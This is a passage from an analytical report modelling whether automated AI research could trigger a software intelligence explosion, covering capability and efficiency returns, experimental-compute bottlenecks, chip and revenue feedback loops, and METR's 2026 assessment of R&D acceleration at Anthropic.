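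The defence is internally consistent, but it assumes that each step up in ability is worth as much as the last, including steps beyond any human. The evidence for the size of a step is also thin. Davidson's median values imply that ten times as much effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) makes research four times as fast. When Davidson recalculated this from a survey of AI researchers, he got 2.2 times, or a little over half as many doublings. He conceded that the model might give too much weight to smarter AI, but he also distrusted the lower figure because it seemed to make doubling training compute less useful than running twice as many copies.

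### A model with two conditions

Tadepalli's October 2026 model addresses the objection by dividing AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. A thousand copies of a weak AI system can speed up the tasks that system can do, but contribute nothing to the others. AI can therefore improve in *capability*, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, the research output it produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute.

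The law of motion for software stays the same. Tadepalli makes capability and efficiency depend on an abstract level of technology, but since that level has no natural units, we can measure it by efficiency and keep the symbol A. The share of tasks that only people can do, h, then shrinks as software improves:

h = A^(−μ)

A higher μ (mu) means that each doubling of efficiency goes with a larger expansion of what AI can do. The lab has a fixed human staff, L, and a fixed stock of chips. The AI labour those chips supply, X, is proportional to A. Total research is

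R = [(1 − h)^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + h^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. Tadepalli assumes it is below one, so the scarcer kind of labour becomes a bottleneck. The formula applies while AI labour is plentiful on the tasks AI can do. If AI labour is spread so thinly that those tasks get less work than the human ones, people start helping with them, and R is L + X.

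The table shows the formula's results at σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline. Research is measured in multiples of what the human staff would achieve alone.

| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | Only people can do 50% of tasks | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| 100,000 | 5.9 | 354 | 39,500 |

In the 50% column, ten thousand times as much AI labour raises research by less than 40%. AI finishes its half of the work almost instantly, and the lab waits for its people to do the rest. Economists call this a Baumol effect. In the top row, extending AI from 90% of tasks to 99% adds nothing, because the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Research grows enormously only when the amount of AI labour and the share of tasks it can do both increase.

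The limit that people impose is

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

Suppose AI can do 95% of tasks. Forethought notes that if the lab moves all its people to the remaining 5%, those tasks get twenty times as much human effort as before. If research requires every task in fixed proportion (σ = 0), output can rise at most twentyfold. If tasks can partly replace one another, the limit is higher, about 2,200-fold when σ is 0.61.

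To find out whether progress accelerates, put each limit into the law of motion. When AI labour is the bottleneck, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A rises only if λ exceeds β, as in the simple theory. When people are the bottleneck, R grows as A^(μ/(1−σ)), and the growth rate rises only if λμ/(1−σ) exceeds β. This gives two returns:

efficiency returns = λ / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

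In the long run, the lower of the capability returns and the efficiency returns determines the pace of progress, so an explosion requires both to exceed one. If the capability returns are 5 and the efficiency returns are 0.8, progress eventually slows exactly as it would if both were 0.8. Very fast growth in capability can't make up for low efficiency returns because it doesn't supply more AI researchers, and very fast growth in efficiency can't make up for low capability returns because the extra researchers can't do the tasks that are holding up progress.

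Tadepalli still partly assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable. Within a single task, an AI system that does excellent work counts the same as one that does adequate work more cheaply. This is more plausible for one task than for research as a whole, but it affects the estimate because Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how fast the cost of a fixed test score falls. If Davidson is right that labs gain more from smarter models than from cheaper ones, this measure understates the true efficiency returns.

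### Measuring the two returns

The efficiency returns are the familiar ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth, 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. Estimating the capability returns requires measuring how fast the share of AI research tasks that only humans can do is shrinking, and nobody publishes a list of which tasks AI can do.

Tadepalli works around this by using task length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a *time horizon* for each leading model, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Since 2023 the time horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 log points a year. If AI can do every task up to its time horizon and none beyond it, the human-only share is the share of working hours spent on longer tasks.

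Tadepalli assumes that this share follows a power law, so that each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the remaining human work. From METR's own test tasks, Tadepalli estimates an exponent of 1.31, which makes the fraction about 60%. Only 46% of the growth in time horizons counts, because the rest came from larger training budgets, which a lab with fixed chips wouldn't have. The calculation is then

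capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86)

which comes to 3.45 with unrounded inputs.

This estimate is well above one, but its exponent comes from only fifteen tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes every task above one hour, the exponent falls to 0.52, which would reduce the capability returns to about 1.4. The value of σ is also uncertain. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from the GATE model and notes that no direct estimate exists for AI research. If tasks couldn't replace one another at all, the returns would again be about 1.4, and combining both changes would reduce them to 0.5. Much of the work that remains for people probably consists of projects lasting weeks or months, which the data don't include. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which real research often lacks.

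The two conditions describe the long run, and the first effects of automation can be quite different. If a lab has a thousand times as much AI labour as human labour but its AI can do only half the tasks, then at the baseline values the next doubling of efficiency cuts the share of tasks only humans can do from 50% to 21% and raises research almost ninefold. Once AI does nearly all the tasks, a doubling of efficiency only doubles research. A leading lab could therefore extend its lead over a follower while automating its remaining tasks, even if its efficiency returns were somewhat below one and its lead would later shrink.

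### Why 49% is not a forecast

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times and calculated both returns each time.

| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Share of draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

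Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceed one in 49% of draws. Only capability returns do so in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. The median capability returns are lower than the baseline because the ranges for σ and the power-law exponent extend further down than up.

Tadepalli explicitly rejects reading 49% as the probability of a software intelligence explosion. The figure is a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. It would be a probability only if the model were right and those ranges correctly described how likely each value is, and neither condition is close to established. For instance, the weights on the four measurements behind the efficiency figure are Tadepalli's judgement.

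The result is also very sensitive because the efficiency returns are centred so close to one. Counting experimental compute as a research input lowers the central value to 0.80. With the same spread, the efficiency returns would exceed one in only about 30% of draws, so an explosion could be no more common than that. If the right input is instead research staff across the whole sector, which has grown much more slowly, the returns would exceed one in nearly every draw. In the original simulation, an explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

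Efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, and this finding is more robust. The efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and that share doesn't depend on how fast research input grew, because both returns have the same denominator. It does depend on the data about long tasks and on σ.

Tadepalli therefore suggests that a government wanting to prevent an explosion should concentrate on slowing efficiency gains, and calculates that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough at the baseline. In practice, nobody could aim that precisely, because the 95% interval runs from less than half the baseline to more than twice it. The necessary reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

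### What the model leaves out

The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but omits the computing power they need to test their ideas. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore stop an explosion even in draws where both returns exceed one.

Tadepalli's model also makes little allowance for AI that is better than any person at choosing what to work on, a skill researchers call research taste. Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on this skill. The model counts superhuman taste only as higher efficiency on the task of choosing research directions. If better choices also made all the other tasks more productive, the model would understate the returns.

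Finally, the model always leaves some tasks to people, and Tadepalli says that fully automated research would need a different model. The formulas suggest that with no human-only tasks left, the capability condition would disappear, because people could no longer be a bottleneck. An explosion would then require only efficiency returns above one, which would raise the share of draws with an explosion from 49% to 56%. Full automation would thus make little difference to the long-run result, because in most of the draws without an explosion, the obstacle is that the efficiency of running AI researchers doesn't improve fast enough.

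## Could a shortage of computing power for experiments keep the feedback below one?

As software improves, a fixed stock of chips can run more and more AI researchers. But those researchers also need chips to train and test models, because nobody can reliably predict from theory whether a change to a network or its training text will help. If a lab's AI workforce grows a hundredfold and its hardware doesn't grow, each researcher has a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. At some point the lab may have far more good ideas than it can test.

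Experiments already use most of the computing power that labs devote to research. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 is 90%, and Cunningham and colleagues cite similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. A lab could move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments, but if experiments already had 90% of its research chips, this would increase the computing power for experiments by at most 11%.

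Experiments also take time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that some of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips let a lab run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

### When labour grows and compute doesn't

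How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experimenting. Researchers with little computing power can choose their experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early or draw conclusions from small models. Economists describe such trade-offs with a constant-elasticity production function, the kind of formula Tadepalli uses to combine human and AI labour. With L for all research labour, human and AI, and K for experimental compute, it is

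R = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ (gamma) is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = K^γ · L^(1−γ). The elasticity of substitution, σ, has a concrete meaning for a lab that keeps its costs down: if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the lab uses about σ% more compute per researcher.

The table shows the factor by which a lab's research output increases when its labour grows and its compute stays fixed, with labour and compute weighted equally.

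| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | none |

When σ is below 1, research can't pass a fixed ceiling, however many AI researchers the lab adds and however fast they think. Extra labour becomes less useful long before research reaches that ceiling. At σ = 0.83, an extra 1% of labour adds 0.5% to research at the start, but only 0.2% once labour has grown a thousandfold.

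Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when the loop speeds up if AI systems can fully replace human researchers and experimental compute stays fixed. In terms of r, their conditions are:

- If σ is above one, r must exceed one, as in the simple theory.
- If σ is exactly one, (1 − γ) · r must exceed one, because each doubling of labour adds only 1 − γ doublings of research.
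- If σ is below one, the difficulty exponent β must be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because if β were negative, a constant staff of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI. So if σ is below one and nothing else relieves the shortage, the feedback loop almost certainly fades.

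Even if σ = 1, r would have to be high for the feedback to exceed one. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, gives compute a weight of about two thirds. AI systems would multiply only the labour, which has the remaining third, so r must exceed three. The paper's growth rates are 1.1 log points a year for efficiency and about 1.15 for all research inputs together, so r is 0.96 and the feedback is a third of that, or 0.32.

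### What the labs' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded as computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If labs raised compute per employee more than in proportion to this price change, σ is above one and the two inputs are good substitutes; if they raised it less, σ is below one.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, in 2023 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu's main estimates use 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and compute prices from the cost of renting chips. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites.

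Whitfill and Wu did their analysis in two ways, one with raw computing power as the input and the other with *near-frontier experiments*, meaning experiments close in size to the lab's largest training runs. As those runs grow, each such experiment needs more compute, so the number a lab can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
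|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

With raw compute, labour can replace compute so easily that the loop needs only r above one. With near-frontier experiments, σ is close to zero, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. (A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

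The same spending supports both conclusions because compute got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive, as training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Labs that bought much more compute per employee did so either because compute was cheaper or because they couldn't do without near-frontier experiments, even at a higher price.

Both estimates are weakly supported. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not affect the results, but if it varied, both results could be distorted. The problem is worse for the near-frontier estimate, because the assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company and year. In effect, that regression can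 measure only how headcount varied with relative prices at a given training budget. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that its result could be badly wrong.

The 0.89 in the bottom row is below one, although the paper describes it as qualitatively similar to the main result. It comes from assuming that better software makes computing power effectively cheaper, with efficiency doubling every eight months. But software that doubles what a chip can do also doubles the effective compute each researcher uses, and the adjustment appears to include only the change in price. Including both would lower the main estimate towards one, but only to roughly 1.5.

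Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. They also note that nobody knows whether labs need more experimental compute as their training runs grow. The two versions differ on this assumption.

### Cheaper experiments

Without good data from AI labs, sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. Epoch AI pointed to a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a value this low would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reconstructs the argument. With equal weights, a σ of about 0.7 would limit software progress to six times today's pace, even with unlimited superintelligent labour. Across the economic estimates Davidson considers, the limit ranges from about 2 to 100 times today's pace.

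Davidson finds limits below ten implausible because abundant labour could do so much to improve experiments and speed up every step of training. He also objects that economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates also count additional workers but not smarter ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms invent production methods that suit the inputs they have, and AI researchers might invent such methods in weeks. Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

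This range depends a good deal on his intuition about the maximum speed, and it is less reassuring than he suggests. He argues that the choice of σ within it matters little as long as total labour is no more than a thousand times the human contribution. But at a thousand times, the formula gives 32 times as much research at σ = 1 and only 10 times at σ = 0.83.

His best argument doesn't depend on σ at all. Researchers need experiments, and better software makes experiments cheaper. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many test models of a given ability. In the production function, doubling both inputs doubles research, whatever the value of σ:

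R = F(A · K, A · L) = A · F(K, L)

Research input is then proportional to A, as in the simple theory, and the loop speeds up whenever r exceeds one. An explosion would be possible even if σ were 0.1, because no essential input would stay fixed.

The argument holds only if the compute needed for experiments falls about as fast as the compute needed for AI labour. This isn't guaranteed, since experiments mostly involve training models and AI labour comes from running them. If σ is below one, the scarcer input limits how fast research input grows. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets the same compute run only about 1.4 times as many experiments, which is half a doubling. Research input then eventually grows half as fast as efficiency, and r must exceed two for the feedback to exceed one. If the compute needed per experiment doesn't fall at all, the condition becomes Whitfill and Wu's, and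 no positive β is low enough to meet it.

### Tests near frontier scale

A sceptic can reply that researchers learn too little from tests on small models, and that progress depends on experiments that each use, say, 1% of the lab's computing power. Better software doesn't let the lab run more of these experiments. It makes each one more effective, but it does the same for the largest training run, so the ratio between them doesn't change.

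Davidson answers that labs may be able to draw conclusions from ever smaller experiments. The retraining study by Gundlach and colleagues gives some support to both sides. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a single small test would have understated it. But the researchers found this by training small models at several sizes and extrapolating, which is what a lab short of compute would do.

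Davidson also argues that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. Over ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so the world could run fewer of these experiments each year, yet he sees no sign of a slowdown. This is decent evidence against a σ near zero, but a moderate bottleneck could still exist, because research staff grew rapidly over the same period and may have compensated for the shortage.

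It is also unclear how scarce such experiments are at a leading lab. If the 90% estimate for OpenAI is right, the company could have run 900 experiments in 2024, each a hundredth the size of all its final training runs combined. With Whitfill and Wu's ratio of one to three, it could have run only 33.

A lab with fixed hardware could avoid the problem for a while if it stopped trying to make its best model more capable. It would use each gain in efficiency to train equally good models with less computing power, so the number of full-scale experiments it could run would double with every doubling of efficiency. It would have more AI researchers, but they would be no smarter. Without the gain from greater capability, Davidson and Houlden's estimate of r falls from 1.2 to about 0.6. A lab may therefore have to choose between returns that are too low and too few experiments, unless small experiments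 turn out to be informative enough.

Davidson takes the computing bottleneck seriously but still estimates a 10–40% chance of a software explosion, meaning at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

### Loops through chips and revenue

All of this assumes fixed hardware. Over several years, better AI can lead to more and better chips, which can run experiments as well as AI researchers. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* separates the software loop from two slower ones, one in which AI improves chip technology and one in which it expands chip production. Forethought puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production.

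Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model these connections as a network in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). Progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They record how strongly progress in each field speeds up progress in every other field, then use these figures to calculate the dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops. If it exceeds one, growth in the model accelerates without limit.

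Suppose AI systems do all the research on both software and chips, and that better software and better chips each increase the amount of AI research in proportion. The law of motion then implies that growth accelerates if the returns in software and the returns in chips add up to more than one. Returns of 0.7 and 0.5 would be enough, although progress would slow down in either field alone. If chip research has returns anywhere near the 5 implied by the data of Bloom and colleagues, software hardly needs to contribute. The hard part is getting AI to do all the work on chips, including the work in factories.

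Revenue from better software can also strengthen the feedback by paying for more chips. Suppose r is 0.7 and each doubling of software efficiency eventually brings in enough revenue for half a doubling of chips. Research input then rises by 1.5 doublings, which lead to 1.05 further doublings of efficiency, just enough for progress to accelerate. This acceleration depends on software progress funding the chips. If the chip stock doubled every year for other reasons, efficiency growth would settle at about 2.3 doublings a year, which is very fast but steady.

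Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can work within a single company, which earns more from better models and uses the revenue to buy more chips and data. They consider it self-evident that this is already happening. The loop's strength is hard to measure, though, because investors rather than customers still fund most of labs' spending. A lab's budget may therefore depend more on what investors expect from its next model than on what its current one earns.

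In a simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this in the simulation if tasks are automated fast enough. The six-year figure is only as reliable as the model, in which growth becomes infinite, as it does in the simple theory. But the result shows that a shortage of experimental compute could stop a *software* intelligence explosion without stopping an acceleration that takes years and includes hardware.

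### What a compute bottleneck does to a lead

Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in a 2025 essay on export controls that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can help make smarter ones. Whether a head start is enough depends on what limits AI research.

Take two labs with the same chips, the leader's software being twice as efficient as the follower's, and let r = 1.2 and λ = 1. With the follower starting at an efficiency of 1 and improving at an initial rate of 1 a year, the law of motion gives these ratios:

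| | At the start | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grows with software efficiency | 2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Experimental compute limits research | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

In the bottom row, better software no longer increases the amount of research, so the leader differs from its rivals only in having already found the easier improvements. Its lead shrinks even though r is above one.

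If the follower in the bottom row had twice the leader's experimental compute, it would overtake the leader after about eleven months. Its lead would then level off at about 2.3-fold, the same long-run advantage that a lab gets from twice as many human researchers at this r. A compute bottleneck therefore erases head starts and limits how far ahead a better-equipped lab can get, as long as the labs' shares of compute don't change.

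The relevant measure is a lab's share of computing power for experiments, which can differ from its share of all chips. A company that serves hundreds of millions of users may own more hardware than a rival and still have less left over for research. If near-frontier experiments are what matter, aiming for larger models also uses up compute. With the same compute, a follower that settles for training runs half the size can do twice as many experiments at its own frontier, although it learns only about smaller models.

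A leader can still protect its position by using the money its head start brings in to buy more chips, if a supplier is willing to sell them.

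## Do recent measurements inside AI companies show feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

By late 2026 there was good evidence that AI had sped up research inside at least one leading lab. That speedup alone is weak evidence about the size of r. AI can make researchers more productive while the lab's models improve no faster than before, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. AI can also make the models improve faster for a year or two before progress slows again. The value of r is above one only if the feedback is strong enough to keep progress accelerating with a fixed staff and stock of chips. An auditor could therefore correctly report that AI had doubled the pace of progress even if r were 0.5.

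### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a news summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models free for the work.

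METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from all the results. A model can therefore get a score without being tested on every benchmark. According to the explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits one straight line to the scores from the earlier period and another to those from the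 later period, then divides the second slope by the first.

By this method, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method of analysis, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

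The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that it rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once it included recent internal models. With public models alone, he thinks one could still argue that there was a single jump when the company introduced its Mythos models, with no change in the trend. A LessWrong user re-plotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Such a jump would probably come from a bigger model and be little evidence about feedback.

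Even a perfectly measured doubling in the rate of progress wouldn't show that the acceleration sustains itself. The index rises by roughly the same amount for every doubling of effective training compute, so steady exponential progress appears as a straight line. Self-sustaining acceleration would appear as a line that keeps bending upwards while staff and chips stay the same. Fitting two straight lines can show that the slope has changed once, but not whether it is still rising. Inputs also grew. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

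METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably mattered in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life". So the 80% mostly comes from people working with AI rather than from the fully automated loop to which r applies.

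Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, even for the people who saw it.

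METR's judgement still deserves weight, because a surprising result is harder to dismiss as wishful thinking. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public report that the company has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. A doubled pace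 may well be dangerous enough to justify such a threshold, but it is compatible with r above or below one.

### How much was due to computing power?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but labs also use a great deal of compute to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this research compute probably accounts for much of what METR credits to AI. The argument uses a production function from Greenblatt:

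pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so each chip available for experiments becomes more valuable. If the price of a chip stays constant however many the lab buys, the lab's best choice is to increase its research compute K-fold too. The pace of progress then rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the increase and compute 45%.

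Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI, 36% to research compute and 20% to everything else. If progress is twice as fast overall, the estimate of AI's contribution falls from a factor of about 1.74 (2^0.8) to about 1.36 (2^0.44).

In explaining why Anthropic is moving faster, it is fair to credit AI with the added compute as well as the gain in researchers' productivity, because Anthropic would have had less reason to add the compute without that gain. But r describes a lab that can't add chips, so Tadepalli's split is the right one for estimating it. With research compute fixed, doubling research labour would raise the pace by only 46%. Unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need, r would have to exceed about 1.8 for the loop to accelerate.

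The weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives. Fourfold annual growth in compute spending makes it plausible, but that figure includes the computing used to serve customers. Spending had also been growing quickly for years, so steady growth was already contributing to the earlier pace of progress. For compute to explain why progress sped up, research compute must have started growing faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs regularly publish how they allocate compute, which could show whether this happened if the figures went back far enough.

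Chips may also become more expensive as a lab uses more of them, because it has to take them from training or paying customers. The lab would then add less research compute, and AI's share of the acceleration would be higher. A machine-written summary, Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), says the cost of an extra unit of research compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. The production function gives the same answer for AI's share of the combined contribution of labour and compute. A 2.5-fold rise is very steep, so research compute probably explains a good part of the acceleration, though perhaps less than 36%.

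### The 15% test

Cunningham and colleagues designed a test of whether the feedback sustains itself, which they define as AI being able to accelerate progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Their test follows one improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these links gives

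feedback = r × u × 6.5

and acceleration sustains itself if the result is above one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index rises 6.5 points each time algorithmic efficiency rises by one log point, or about 2.7-fold. This is the same slope as the 4.5 points per doubling used earlier to compare two labs.

They set r to one by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of total research input. They take efficiency to triple every year and assume research input does too, because lab staff and the supply of AI chips have both grown at about that rate. Many of the historical estimates rely on the same quick division.

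The last number, u, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more index point. Nobody has measured it properly, so they solve for the value it would need:

u > 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

For the feedback to sustain itself, one more point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

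If AI did all the research and doubling efficiency always doubled research input, u would be 1/6.5 and the feedback would equal r. While people still do part of the work, a better model may raise research input by less than this, and then an r above one is not enough for the feedback to sustain itself.

To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues used the sixteen-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of that range. For the end, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over sixteen points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, per point. The feedback is then about 0.56, meaning that each doubling of efficiency brings enough extra research for a little over half of another doubling.

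The 9% is probably too high for that period. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. The survey also measures only labour, which is one part of research. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, a fourfold labour gain doubles research effort, which again gives 4% per point. Other evidence doesn't narrow the range much. Kwa (2026) infers from the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic's engineers merge that coding agents alone have made researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

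The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI now believes, and research input still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, but the 4% estimates would not. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so research input may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. If it is, r is lower and the threshold higher. In a METR note on the paper, two of its authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

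### Is the gain per point rising?

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could hardly help anyone do research. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

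Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reach the same conclusion from METR's report. Models from their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up as large as the one METR's figures imply. They infer that recent index points must have added more to research than earlier ones did. Extending that trend, they expect AI systems that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in the second half of 2027.

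At the threshold of 15% per point, research productivity doubles about every 4.5 points. dprkay puts the recent trend on Anthropic's index at 29 points a year. If those points are comparable to the public index's, which is only roughly true, research productivity would have to double every eight weeks to reach the threshold.

Reports from Anthropic's staff don't suggest anything that fast. The survey in April 2026 gave a fourfold gain, and Cotra cites informal reports of about twelvefold in November. That is a tripling in seven months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but four and a half months is much longer than eight weeks.

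*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines a similar feedback loop without assigning numbers to it. Davidson now sees a much stronger link from better models to more research labour, but he is only slightly more confident that extra labour produces more research when compute is fixed. METR's result is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute growth also accelerates. However, Anthropic wasn't short of new chips, and a bottleneck could still appear at several times today's pace.

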